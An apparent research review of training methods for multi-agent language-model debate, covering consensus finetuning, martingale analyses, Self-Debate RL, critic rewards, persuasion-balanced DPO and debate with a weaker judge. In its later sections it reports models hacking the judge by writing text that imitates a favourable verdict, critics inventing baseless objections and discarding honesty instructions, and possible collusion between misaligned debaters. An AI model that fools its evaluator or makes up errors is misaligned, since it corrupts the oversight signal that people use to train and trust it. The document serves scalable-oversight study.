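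The case for diversity rests more on results over several rounds. Phi-3's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single model stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Its answers also became more alike, while those of the separate models stayed varied. One measure of this variety was how unlikely the other critics' texts were under each critic model, which increased from round to round. Sampling the single model more randomly did not close the gap in accuracy.

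Diversity and accuracy rose together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, since only the separate system had trained critics. A five-round experiment with three separate generators and a single shared critic would help show whether the accuracy gain came from diversity or from the critics.

The paper also includes a small mathematical model of specialisation. Each debater has a skill $S_i$ in each of three topics, and the skills add up to 1. Training on correct answers multiplies each skill by $1 + S_i$, after which the skills are scaled back to a total of 1. A debater with skills of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so a small lead keeps growing. But the fixed total builds specialisation into the model. The model also doesn't guarantee that the debaters develop different specialities. If each debater's leading topic is random, three debaters end up with three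 different topics only $6/27$ of the time, or 22%.

Training and running six models takes a lot of hardware, and the experiments with open models needed 120 to 240 gigabytes of graphics memory. The models also still need to debate after training, since a single trained Phi-3 scored 50.2% on MATH when answering alone and 56.8% when its copies debated. One baseline, STaR, trains on known correct answers and still scored lower than *Multiagent Finetuning*, but its single model answers without debate, so the comparison is weak evidence about label quality.

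### Who decides what is correct

All three methods reward discussions that end in a correct answer, but they check correctness differently. ACC-Collab compares the result with a known answer, MAPoRL uses a learned verifier, and *Multiagent Finetuning* uses the majority answer.

The difference shows when a discussion goes wrong. In the second bakery debate, A and C start with 36, but A switches to B's answer of 42, which becomes the majority. *Multiagent Finetuning* would train generator B on its mistaken first answer. It would also train critic A on the switch from 36 to 42 as a successful correction, teaching it to abandon a right answer. C, the only one to finish with 36, would contribute no training examples. ACC-Collab avoids this by using the known answer.

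A good verifier would probably reject 42 as well. Unlike a list of known answers, it can also score answers to new questions, but its mistakes allow reward hacking. A majority vote also makes mistakes, but the models in *Multiagent Finetuning* only imitate texts from finished debates and don't search for answers that exploit those mistakes.

The results don't clearly show an advantage from training on known answers, though these should give the best signal. Both ACC-Collab and *Multiagent Finetuning* trained Llama-3-8B on MMLU. With known answers, ACC-Collab improved on untrained debate by 0.9 points after one pass and 4.8 after two. With majority labels, *Multiagent Finetuning* improved on untrained debate by 3.0 points after one round. The 3.0-point gain comes from only 500 test questions and a team of six models instead of two, so it can't show that majority labels are as good. As with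 MACA, the models improved despite wrong labels in the training data.

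## Training a model to use other models' answers

A team like ACC-Collab's gains from discussion only if its members change their wrong answers and keep their correct ones. Untrained models tend to adopt their peers' answers too easily. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), peers who all gave a wrong answer raised the rate at which models abandoned a correct one from 15.6% to 62.9%. Peers who were all correct raised the rate at which mistaken models corrected themselves only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The peers gave no reasons, and the questions that a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so the imbalance may be smaller in a real debate.

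### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave a mathematical reason to expect little from ordinary debate. In their model, each debater holds a number of points for every possible answer. The share of points on an answer is the debater's belief in it, and also the probability that the debater gives that answer. After each round, the debater adds one point for every answer it reads, including its own. Its belief in the correct answer becomes

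$$p_t = \frac{a_{t-1} + c_t}{s_{t-1} + n},$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the number of points it held for the correct answer, $s_{t-1}$ is the total number of points it held, and $c_t$ of the $n$ answers it read were correct.

Suppose three copies of a model debate the bakery question, and each starts with three points for 36, the right answer, and two for 42. Each copy's belief in 36 is 0.6. After they read one another's answers, there are four possible results:

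| Copies that answered 36 | Probability | New belief in 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates move the copies towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

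Voting helps in this example. At least two of the three first answers are right 64.8% of the time. If the copies read one another's answers and then vote on their new ones, this falls slightly to 64.2%, because the same three answers have influenced every voter.

The proof requires each debater's belief to match the average belief of the debaters it reads, which is true when identical copies all read one another. It also assumes that every solution adds one point, however good or bad its reasoning. A debater that noticed the missing subtraction in a solution ending in 42 would break this assumption. The theorem therefore describes debaters that can't tell good answers from bad ones, and experiments are needed to show whether real models can.

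Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a model on seven tests. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% when the copies voted on their first answers, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Voting also used less computation than debate. The debaters' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most tests, as a martingale would. But it sometimes drifted up or down. Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic between the first and fifth rounds, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 63.4% to 69.8% on arithmetic between the first and second.

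To test how much a strong drift towards the truth would help, Choi and colleagues made any debater that reached the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%. The rule requires the answer key and also preserves lucky guesses, so this figure is more of an upper limit than a goal. Two practical rules that favoured the majority's answer instead reached about 76% after two rounds, roughly the same as a plain vote.

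Other theoretical work reaches more hopeful conclusions by changing the assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the correct answer rises on average if debaters also share confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theorem that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions when debaters infer the concept behind a question.

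*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the net gain from debate into three parts: correct minority answers that debate turns into the final answer, correct answers that first appear during debate, and correct majority answers that debate overturns. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at least one debater has the right answer on 15 of the other 30. If debate corrects six of those 15, finds one right answer that nobody had, and overturns four of the 70 correct answers, the net gain is three questions.

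In tests, Qwen2.5-3B showed no drift towards the truth, but the newer Qwen3-4B did. At a matched budget, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote among 20 answers. However, most of that difference came from one set of 60 questions about morality.

### Self-Debate RL

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model of Choi and colleagues with what they call private critique. After reading the other answers, a debater also hands out $m$ points according to its own assessment of them. Suppose it puts $b$ of these points on the correct answer, on average. If each answer it reads still counts for one point, its expected belief in the correct answer changes by

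$$\frac{b - m\,p}{s + m + n},$$

where $p$ is its belief before the round and $s$ is the number of points it already holds. A critique that merely repeats the debater's existing belief has $b = mp$, which leaves the martingale in place.

In the bakery example, suppose each copy hands out two points. A neutral critique would put 1.2 of them on 36. If the copies do better and put 1.6 on 36, their expected belief rises by $0.4/10 = 0.04$, from 0.6 to 0.64. If they put only 0.8 on it, it falls to 0.56. The gains shrink because points accumulate. In the second round, the same advantage of 0.4 adds only $0.4/15$, or about 0.027.

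Debaters that read one another also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. By the formula in the paper, $N$ voters whose answers have correlation $\rho$ are worth $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Together, the two effects predict that accuracy will rise in early rounds, level off and perhaps fall. The theory doesn't prove that training makes critiques better, though. Liu and colleagues assume this and test it with a method called Self-Debate RL:

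1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. Each correct solution earns a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1.
2. The method picks two of the solutions, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model sees one of them as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt tells it to find where they conflict, criticise the errors, and defend its answer or switch.
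4. The model writes four or eight revisions, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both the first solutions and the revisions.

Suppose five of the eight solutions to the bakery problem end in 42, two in 36 and one in 40. The second way of picking would show the model one solution ending in 42 and one ending in 36, the two most common answers. Only revisions ending in 36 would earn +1, because the reward depends on the known answer rather than the most common one. The method also shuffles the order of the two solutions, because the most common answer is usually right and the model might otherwise learn to favor whichever came first.

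The comparison model was trained on the same problems with the same reinforcement learning algorithm (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) but was never shown a second solution. The next table averages results on four tests: MATH500, AMC 2023, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition. Self-Debate RL used the two most common answers, and the debates had five copies of the model and one exchange.

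| Model | Training | Alone | Vote of five | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-Debate RL | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-Debate RL | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Debate RL | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

After ordinary training, debate barely improved on the vote, as the martingale result would suggest. After Self-Debate RL, debate improved on it by 1.7 to 4.9 points. The models trained with Self-Debate RL also answered better on their own, perhaps because comparing solutions taught them to avoid mistakes or because they received more training.

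When trained for 125 steps instead of 200, Qwen3-4B was slightly worse than the ordinary model in a vote before the debate (51.8% against 52.8%) but better after it (55.8% against 52.9%). This is good evidence that the model had learned something about using other answers that solving problems alone did not teach it.

The changes in individual answers are consistent with this. In debates among ordinary copies of Qwen3-4B, 5.3% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. After Self-Debate RL, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%.

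Better individual revisions don't always produce a better majority vote. On MATH500, the trained copies of Qwen3-4B gained 1.2 points individually during the debate, but their majority vote fell by 1.1 points. One problem was to simplify $(-k+4)+(-2+3k)$, which equals $2k+2$. Some debaters went on to give the coefficient of $k$, 2, as their answer, and more did so after reading one another's solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that long wrong solutions can dominate what the debaters read, since wrong answers to this problem initially averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227.

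Voting over more answers may also work better than debate. When the trained Qwen3-8B voted over 32 answers, it scored 93.6% on AMC 2023, 43.4% on AIME 2024 and 34.4% on AIME 2025. Debate among five copies scored 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula implies that a debate like this can use nearly as many tokens as 30 independent answers when the solutions are long, although tokens a model reads usually cost less than tokens it writes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different test programs, but it leaves open whether a developer should train for debate or just sample more answers from the trained model.

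Liu and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit by prompting Qwen3-4B to reflect on its answer or verify it.

| Instructions in the debate | Ordinary training | Self-Debate RL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Reflect | 44.0 | 51.4 |
| Verify | 43.6 | 49.1 |

The special prompts made both versions worse, so they were no substitute for training. With a third set of prompts, which assigned roles to the debaters, Self-Debate RL was still ahead by 50.7% to 48.3% after three rounds. But testing unhelpful prompts doesn't show that no prompt would work. The comparison omits an obvious candidate, the detailed prompt from training, which gives instructions for comparing two solutions.

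How much the second solution matters is also unclear. SCoRe, an older method, trains a model to revise its answer after a message that there might be an error, with no competing solution to read. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) uses SCoRe as a baseline for this reason. Comparing Self-Debate RL with SCoRe would show whether Self-Debate RL teaches a model to weigh other answers or mainly to check its own.

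The skill carried over to some extent. On four tests outside mathematics, debating lowered the scores of ordinary copies by 1.2 points and raised those of copies trained with Self-Debate RL by 0.2. The trained copies also debated well with different models. A group of three trained copies of Qwen3-4B and two of Qwen2.5-3B gained 5.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the same mixture after ordinary training.

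### MADA-RL and the value of a critic

MADA-RL splits the work between models instead of teaching one model both skills. Pulici and colleagues trained three generators and three critics from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing only small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. As in *Multiagent Finetuning*, the generators write the first answers, and the critics read them and write new ones.

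A critic could earn an ordinary correctness reward just by copying a right answer. MADA-RL therefore compares the critic with the generators, whose accuracy stands for what would have happened without it:

$$A = 2\,(k - g) + \ell.$$

Here $k$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, $g$ is the share of generators that were right, and $\ell$ is a small adjustment for length. Leaving length aside, the critic's score is:

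| Generators that were right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| Two of three | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| All three | 0.00 | −2.00 |

A critic gets the most credit for correctly answering a question that every generator missed, and the largest penalty for missing one that they all had right. These differences in reward affect training less than the table suggests. Like the partners' score in *Compositional RL*, $g$ is the same for every answer the critic tries on a question, so subtracting it affects how noisy the training is but not its average direction. The method does differ from GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation, so it gives different weights to different questions.

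The results fit this reading. Teams with the new score averaged 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for teams whose critics trained with the usual GRPO advantage. This gap could be chance ($p = 0.095$). Teams with copies of the original model in all six roles averaged 39.9%. The trained generators scored only 0.6 points higher than the original model when answering alone, so most of the two-point improvement appeared in the debate.

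Pulici and colleagues also point out that the critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the original model. But Open-RS2, which was not trained as a critic, reached 19.3% in the same role, and its team averaged only 39.4% accuracy. A high correction rate is therefore weak evidence of a team's accuracy, since critics can also change right answers to wrong ones.

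A trained team writes nearly 34,000 tokens per question. The reported accuracy is an average over the critics, not the result of a vote. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the method with voting that uses the same amount of compute. A vote among the generators would have been the natural first comparison.

### Learning both to resist and to accept persuasion

Persuasion-balanced training, which predates both of these methods, uses DPO to teach models when to change their answers (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*).

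To make the training data, two small models discuss trivia questions with known answers. One tries to persuade the other through logic, emotion or a claim to expertise, and the other receives instructions either to agree or to resist. Writing several replies at each turn produces a branching tree of possible discussions. Each reply then gets a score,

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y'),$$

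where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies $y'$ that directly follow it. DPO prefers the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message.

In one example, the question is which singer recorded three James Bond themes. A model has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and its partner argues for Paul McCartney. If the model keeps its answer and two of the next three replies also say Bassey, its reply scores $1 + 2 = 3$. If it switches to McCartney, the discussion ends and the reply scores 0. One drawback of using a total is that keeping a wrong answer could score higher than correctly conceding, because the concession ends the discussion and scores only 1, while several correct replies could follow the wrong one.

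More of the training pairs taught the model to resist persuasion than to accept it, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the resistance pairs to make the two kinds equal in number. They also trained models on each kind alone. Half of the test discussions were attempts to talk the model out of a right answer, and half were attempts to talk it out of a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for Llama-3.1-70B.

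| Training | Started right | Started wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training on only one kind of pair does harm because it rewards a fixed habit. If the preferred reply always keeps the original answer, the model can lower its loss by rejecting every correction, right or wrong. With equal numbers of both kinds, that habit fails on half the pairs, so the model has to compare the two answers. Resist-only training also made some versions of the 70B model refuse to answer at all, which explains why it did badly even when it started with the right answer.

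Most of the improvement came from models keeping right answers when challenged. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.1% to 61.7% when its first answer was right, but only from 59.2% to 60.2% when it was wrong. Mistral-7B became worse at accepting corrections. The training also helped when a user simply disagreed and asked whether the model was sure. Without this training, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after that reply. With balanced training, it stayed at about 73%.

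Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Both answered independently before the discussion, so the model that spoke first was also the first to read its partner's answer and be swayed by it. Without training, the team averaged about 75% when the weaker model spoke first and 69% when the stronger one did. With balanced training for the 70B model, the averages were about 75% and 73%. Speaking order had a similar effect on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, and training nearly removed it there too.

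The training makes a team more dependable, mainly by limiting how much a weaker partner can lower accuracy. But the results don't show that the stronger model needs a partner. When the trained 70B model went first, its final accuracy was 2.1 points lower than when it worked alone.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what made the trained 8B model switch answers. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from just the probability it gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to its partner's. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. Deciding by these probabilities lets a model accept a right answer that it failed to produce itself, but a model that gives a popular myth a higher probability than the truth will reject the correction.

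## The judge's verdict as a reward for correct answers

Self-Debate RL and ACC-Collab need training questions with known answers. Training on a consensus doesn't, but it treats the majority's answer as correct. DEBATunE doesn't determine which side is right. Arnesen and colleagues based the reward on a judge's verdict, but they assigned each debater a side, so the debaters couldn't learn which answer to choose.

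None of these includes the arrangement that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which a model picks its own answer, an opponent attacks it, and the verdict of a weaker judge with no answer key becomes the reward. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test of this idea in August 2026. They used mathematics problems so that they could check the results, but kept the reference answers out of the debate training.

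### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those in the AIME competition. The judge solved about 67% of them on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

The same model plays both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution, with a different prompt for each role. Both reason privately first, and the judge reads only the visible text. Alice's reward is $r$, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's is $1-r$. Using eight votes reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that this judge makes every time. Votes from different judges might correct it, and Carro and colleagues have tested protocols with several judges.

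Each training example works on a single turn:

1. The program picks a turn at random, either the solution or the critique.
2. The model writes any earlier turn once.
3. It writes several versions of the chosen turn, and each version goes on to a verdict.
4. The rewards for these versions update the shared weights.

The critiques in a group therefore all attack the same solution, which makes their rewards comparable.

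Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other training methods. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which there is no Bob and the judge votes on Alice's solution alone. In the other method, RLVR, the reward comes from the reference answers, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge's verdicts could achieve.

In a blog post on the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Bob is there to test her solutions. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they would accept Bob lying if it made Alice's answers more reliable.

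### Where the 45% comes from

The main result is the highest accuracy that Alice reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.74 |
| Reference answers | 77.30 |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45.$$

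The absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points, or 21 more correct answers per thousand problems. Its share of the gap depends heavily on the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the gain would be 66% of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because their analysis treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three baseline runs.

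More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued past its peak, while accuracy with debate stayed near its highest level. Kenton and colleagues could see the baseline's peak because they had the reference answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and would probably end up with a less accurate model from after the peak.

Slower training may also explain the difference, since it could delay reward hacking by itself. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs can't rule this explanation out because they differed only in their random seeds. But accuracy with debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and after that point later versions of Alice and Bob no longer consistently beat earlier ones. This suggests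 that the debate runs had settled and weren't simply further behind. A baseline with the lower learning rate would have tested this more directly.

### How reliable the judge stayed

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right solutions and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right scores 0.

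Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.52. Later in training, with the same number of right solutions, the judge accepts 68 of them and 25 wrong ones. Training would seem to be going well from the reward alone, because approval has risen from 70% to 93%, but the MCC has fallen to about 0.25.

The baseline followed this pattern, with rising rewards and a steadily falling MCC. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem for tasks without checkable answers, where models trained against an ordinary judge received higher and higher rewards from that judge but lower rewards from a stronger one.

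One problem the baseline gets wrong is about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

Alice noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and go first. That gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+1$ places for letter 9, plus the case where it is finished, so the right total is

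$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The judge repeated Alice's steps, including the assumption, and approved her solution, which also contained remarks that imitated a favourable verdict. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained text written as if by the judge or Bob. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

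With debate, this behaviour didn't develop, although Alice still took shortcuts. In one problem she had to find the smallest possible value of a product, and she answered about 15.86. She had checked that the derivative of a cubic had real roots, which doesn't guarantee that the cubic itself has three real roots. Bob pointed out, in under 100 words, that the cubic has only one real root at her answer, so no allowed numbers produce that value. He was right (the true minimum is $22\sqrt{11}-57$, or about 15.97), and the judge ruled against Alice.

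Fooling a judge also seems to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller with a judge than with reference answers, especially with smaller training sets. This is probably because a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every problem, while a method for counting letters helps only on problems of that kind. If so, even a small share of hackable training questions could affect how a model behaves on the rest.

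Kenton and colleagues tried simpler remedies too. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, training with a fixed-weight critic worked no better than training without one. This conflicts with the best-of-N experiments by Arcadia Alignment, where an unselected critic worked about as well as a selected one. But selecting from ten draws applies far less pressure than a long training run, so Alice may have had more time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

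### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words to see what happens when it depends more on the debaters. They then compared the baseline, the two-turn debate and a three-turn version in which Alice answers Bob's critique.

The judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy held up best with three turns and worst with no critic. The three-turn debate with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the two-turn debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the third turn brought no benefit, perhaps because two turns were already enough.

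The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly made confident objections that had no basis in the solution, and Alice's replies also became more aggressive. The judge still focused more on the mathematics in the three-turn version. Alice's chance to correct false objections may help, even if neither side argues in a way developers would want to encourage.

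Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome a prompt that told Alice to give a convincing but wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, and late in training she ignored the instruction. The judge still stayed more reliable with debate than with the baseline. In one version with the weakened judge, the prompts told both players to mislead. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him.

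This is a mild test, as they acknowledge. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and a model whose weights already favour deception might behave differently. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of a misaligned model could agree to fool the judge.

The reward also overrode good instructions. Bob's usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but every concession lowered his reward, and by the end he rarely conceded. Another prompt, which told him to argue against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

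### Why the critic needs a word limit

All of these results required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and Bob won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. Bob's private reasoning had no cap.

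Kenton and colleagues therefore think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models. Bob has a built-in advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for every objection he might make. A moderate advantage is useful because it forces her to write solutions that are hard to attack, but if it is too large, he wins regardless of what she writes.

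The limit can keep out the critiques that the judge needs most. A sentence is enough to say that letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, but a subtle gap in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge that couldn't have found it. The three limits gave similar results on these problems, so there is no sign that this did much harm here. It could do more harm on harder tasks, which are the ones debate is meant for.

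### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment that had a more mixed result. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B debated problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. One version ended with the critique, while the other added a reply from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic.

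The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a model trained only on the judge's verdict and that of a model trained on known answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, especially in the longer version after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully, whether or not it had found an error. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge.

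A model can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, because this kind of training compares each reward with the average for its group, so the overall level of approval doesn't matter. In the bakery example, 36 is right and 42 is wrong. Suppose the judge gives solutions ending in 36 an average score of 0.8 and those ending in 42 an average of 0.3. If a harsher critic lowers these scores to 0.15 and 0.05, the judge is now wrong about most of the correct solutions, but training still favours 36 because it earns more than 42.

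The difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, however, so noise can obscure it more easily. If the critic always wins, both scores are zero and the training signal disappears. That fits what happened to Alice when Bob had no word limit. Hacking by the proposer is worse in this respect, because it can reverse the order of the scores. If a wrong solution that imitates a favourable verdict scores 0.9 and a plain correct one scores 0.7, training moves towards the wrong answer.

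Three differences between the experiments might explain why the judge held up in one and not in the other.

Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems. The researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave it room to improve. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and has to win some other way. Harder problems should give it more real errors to find.

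**Word limits.** The Qwen critic could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much as Bob. This explanation has the best evidence of the three. When Kenton and colleagues left out the limit, they saw the critic take over on their own harder problems, so hard problems alone were evidently not enough to prevent it.

The critic spoke last in both versions of the Qwen experiment, which made it hard for the proposer to answer a false charge. But Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs, where the judge stayed reliable. Speaking order alone therefore can't explain the difference, although it may matter more for weak judges, which did better when Alice could reply.

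The judges also differed, and Llama 3.1 8B was probably easier to sway. The published curves for the Qwen experiment also come from a single random seed, so some details may be due to chance. The most informative next step would be to rerun the Qwen experiment with Bob's word limit and no other changes.

### When a critique makes the reward more accurate

Before training on a judge's verdicts, a developer can check whether a critique makes them more accurate. Elasky and colleagues did this with untrained models on programming problems and logic puzzles, and added mathematics in a follow-up. A proposer writes a solution, and a model stronger than the judge decides whether to agree with it. In the full debate, both sides also write replies.

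The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. In the "Own defence" column, the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Own defence | One critique | Critique and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
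| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

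Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare debate with the proposer's own defence. In mathematics, this one-sided defence made every judge worse, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The baseline that Kenton and colleagues used is closer to the "Solution only" column, against which debate has no advantage for gpt-oss in mathematics and four clear successes remain.

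Where the critique succeeded on code and logic, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and false rejections hardly changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training because they reward mistakes, whereas an occasional false rejection only withholds a reward.

According to Elasky and colleagues, it isn't enough for the critic to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, because the judge also has to check what the critic says. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge often didn't. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead.

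Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. In the follow-up, the judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But a judge that follows its critic this closely is safe only while the critic aims for accuracy, which Bob's reward does not encourage.

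Kenton and colleagues had a related problem when they trained Bob separately, this time using known answers. He learned to judge whether Alice was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing this judge.

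The replies in the table added almost nothing, whereas a third turn helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the setups differ. The critic in the table may agree with a correct solution, which leaves the proposer with no false objection to answer, while Bob always has an incentive to attack. The two sides in the table also wrote their replies at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's latest point, whereas Alice read Bob's critique and replied last. Training had also taught Bob to make unfounded objections, which untrained critics made less often. Elasky and colleagues measured only label accuracy and say that replies might still be useful during training.

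### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

Word limits are a crude way to keep a debate fair. A more principled approach is to change the game so that debaters gain nothing from misleading arguments. Prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, takes this approach to counter obfuscated arguments.

In this game the prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses the claim whose probability it predicts is least accurate and splits that one further. The process ends with a claim simple enough for a trusted checker to settle. The estimator's probabilities only need to be accurate enough that the prover can't gain by correcting them, so the estimator never has to locate the flaw in a long argument.

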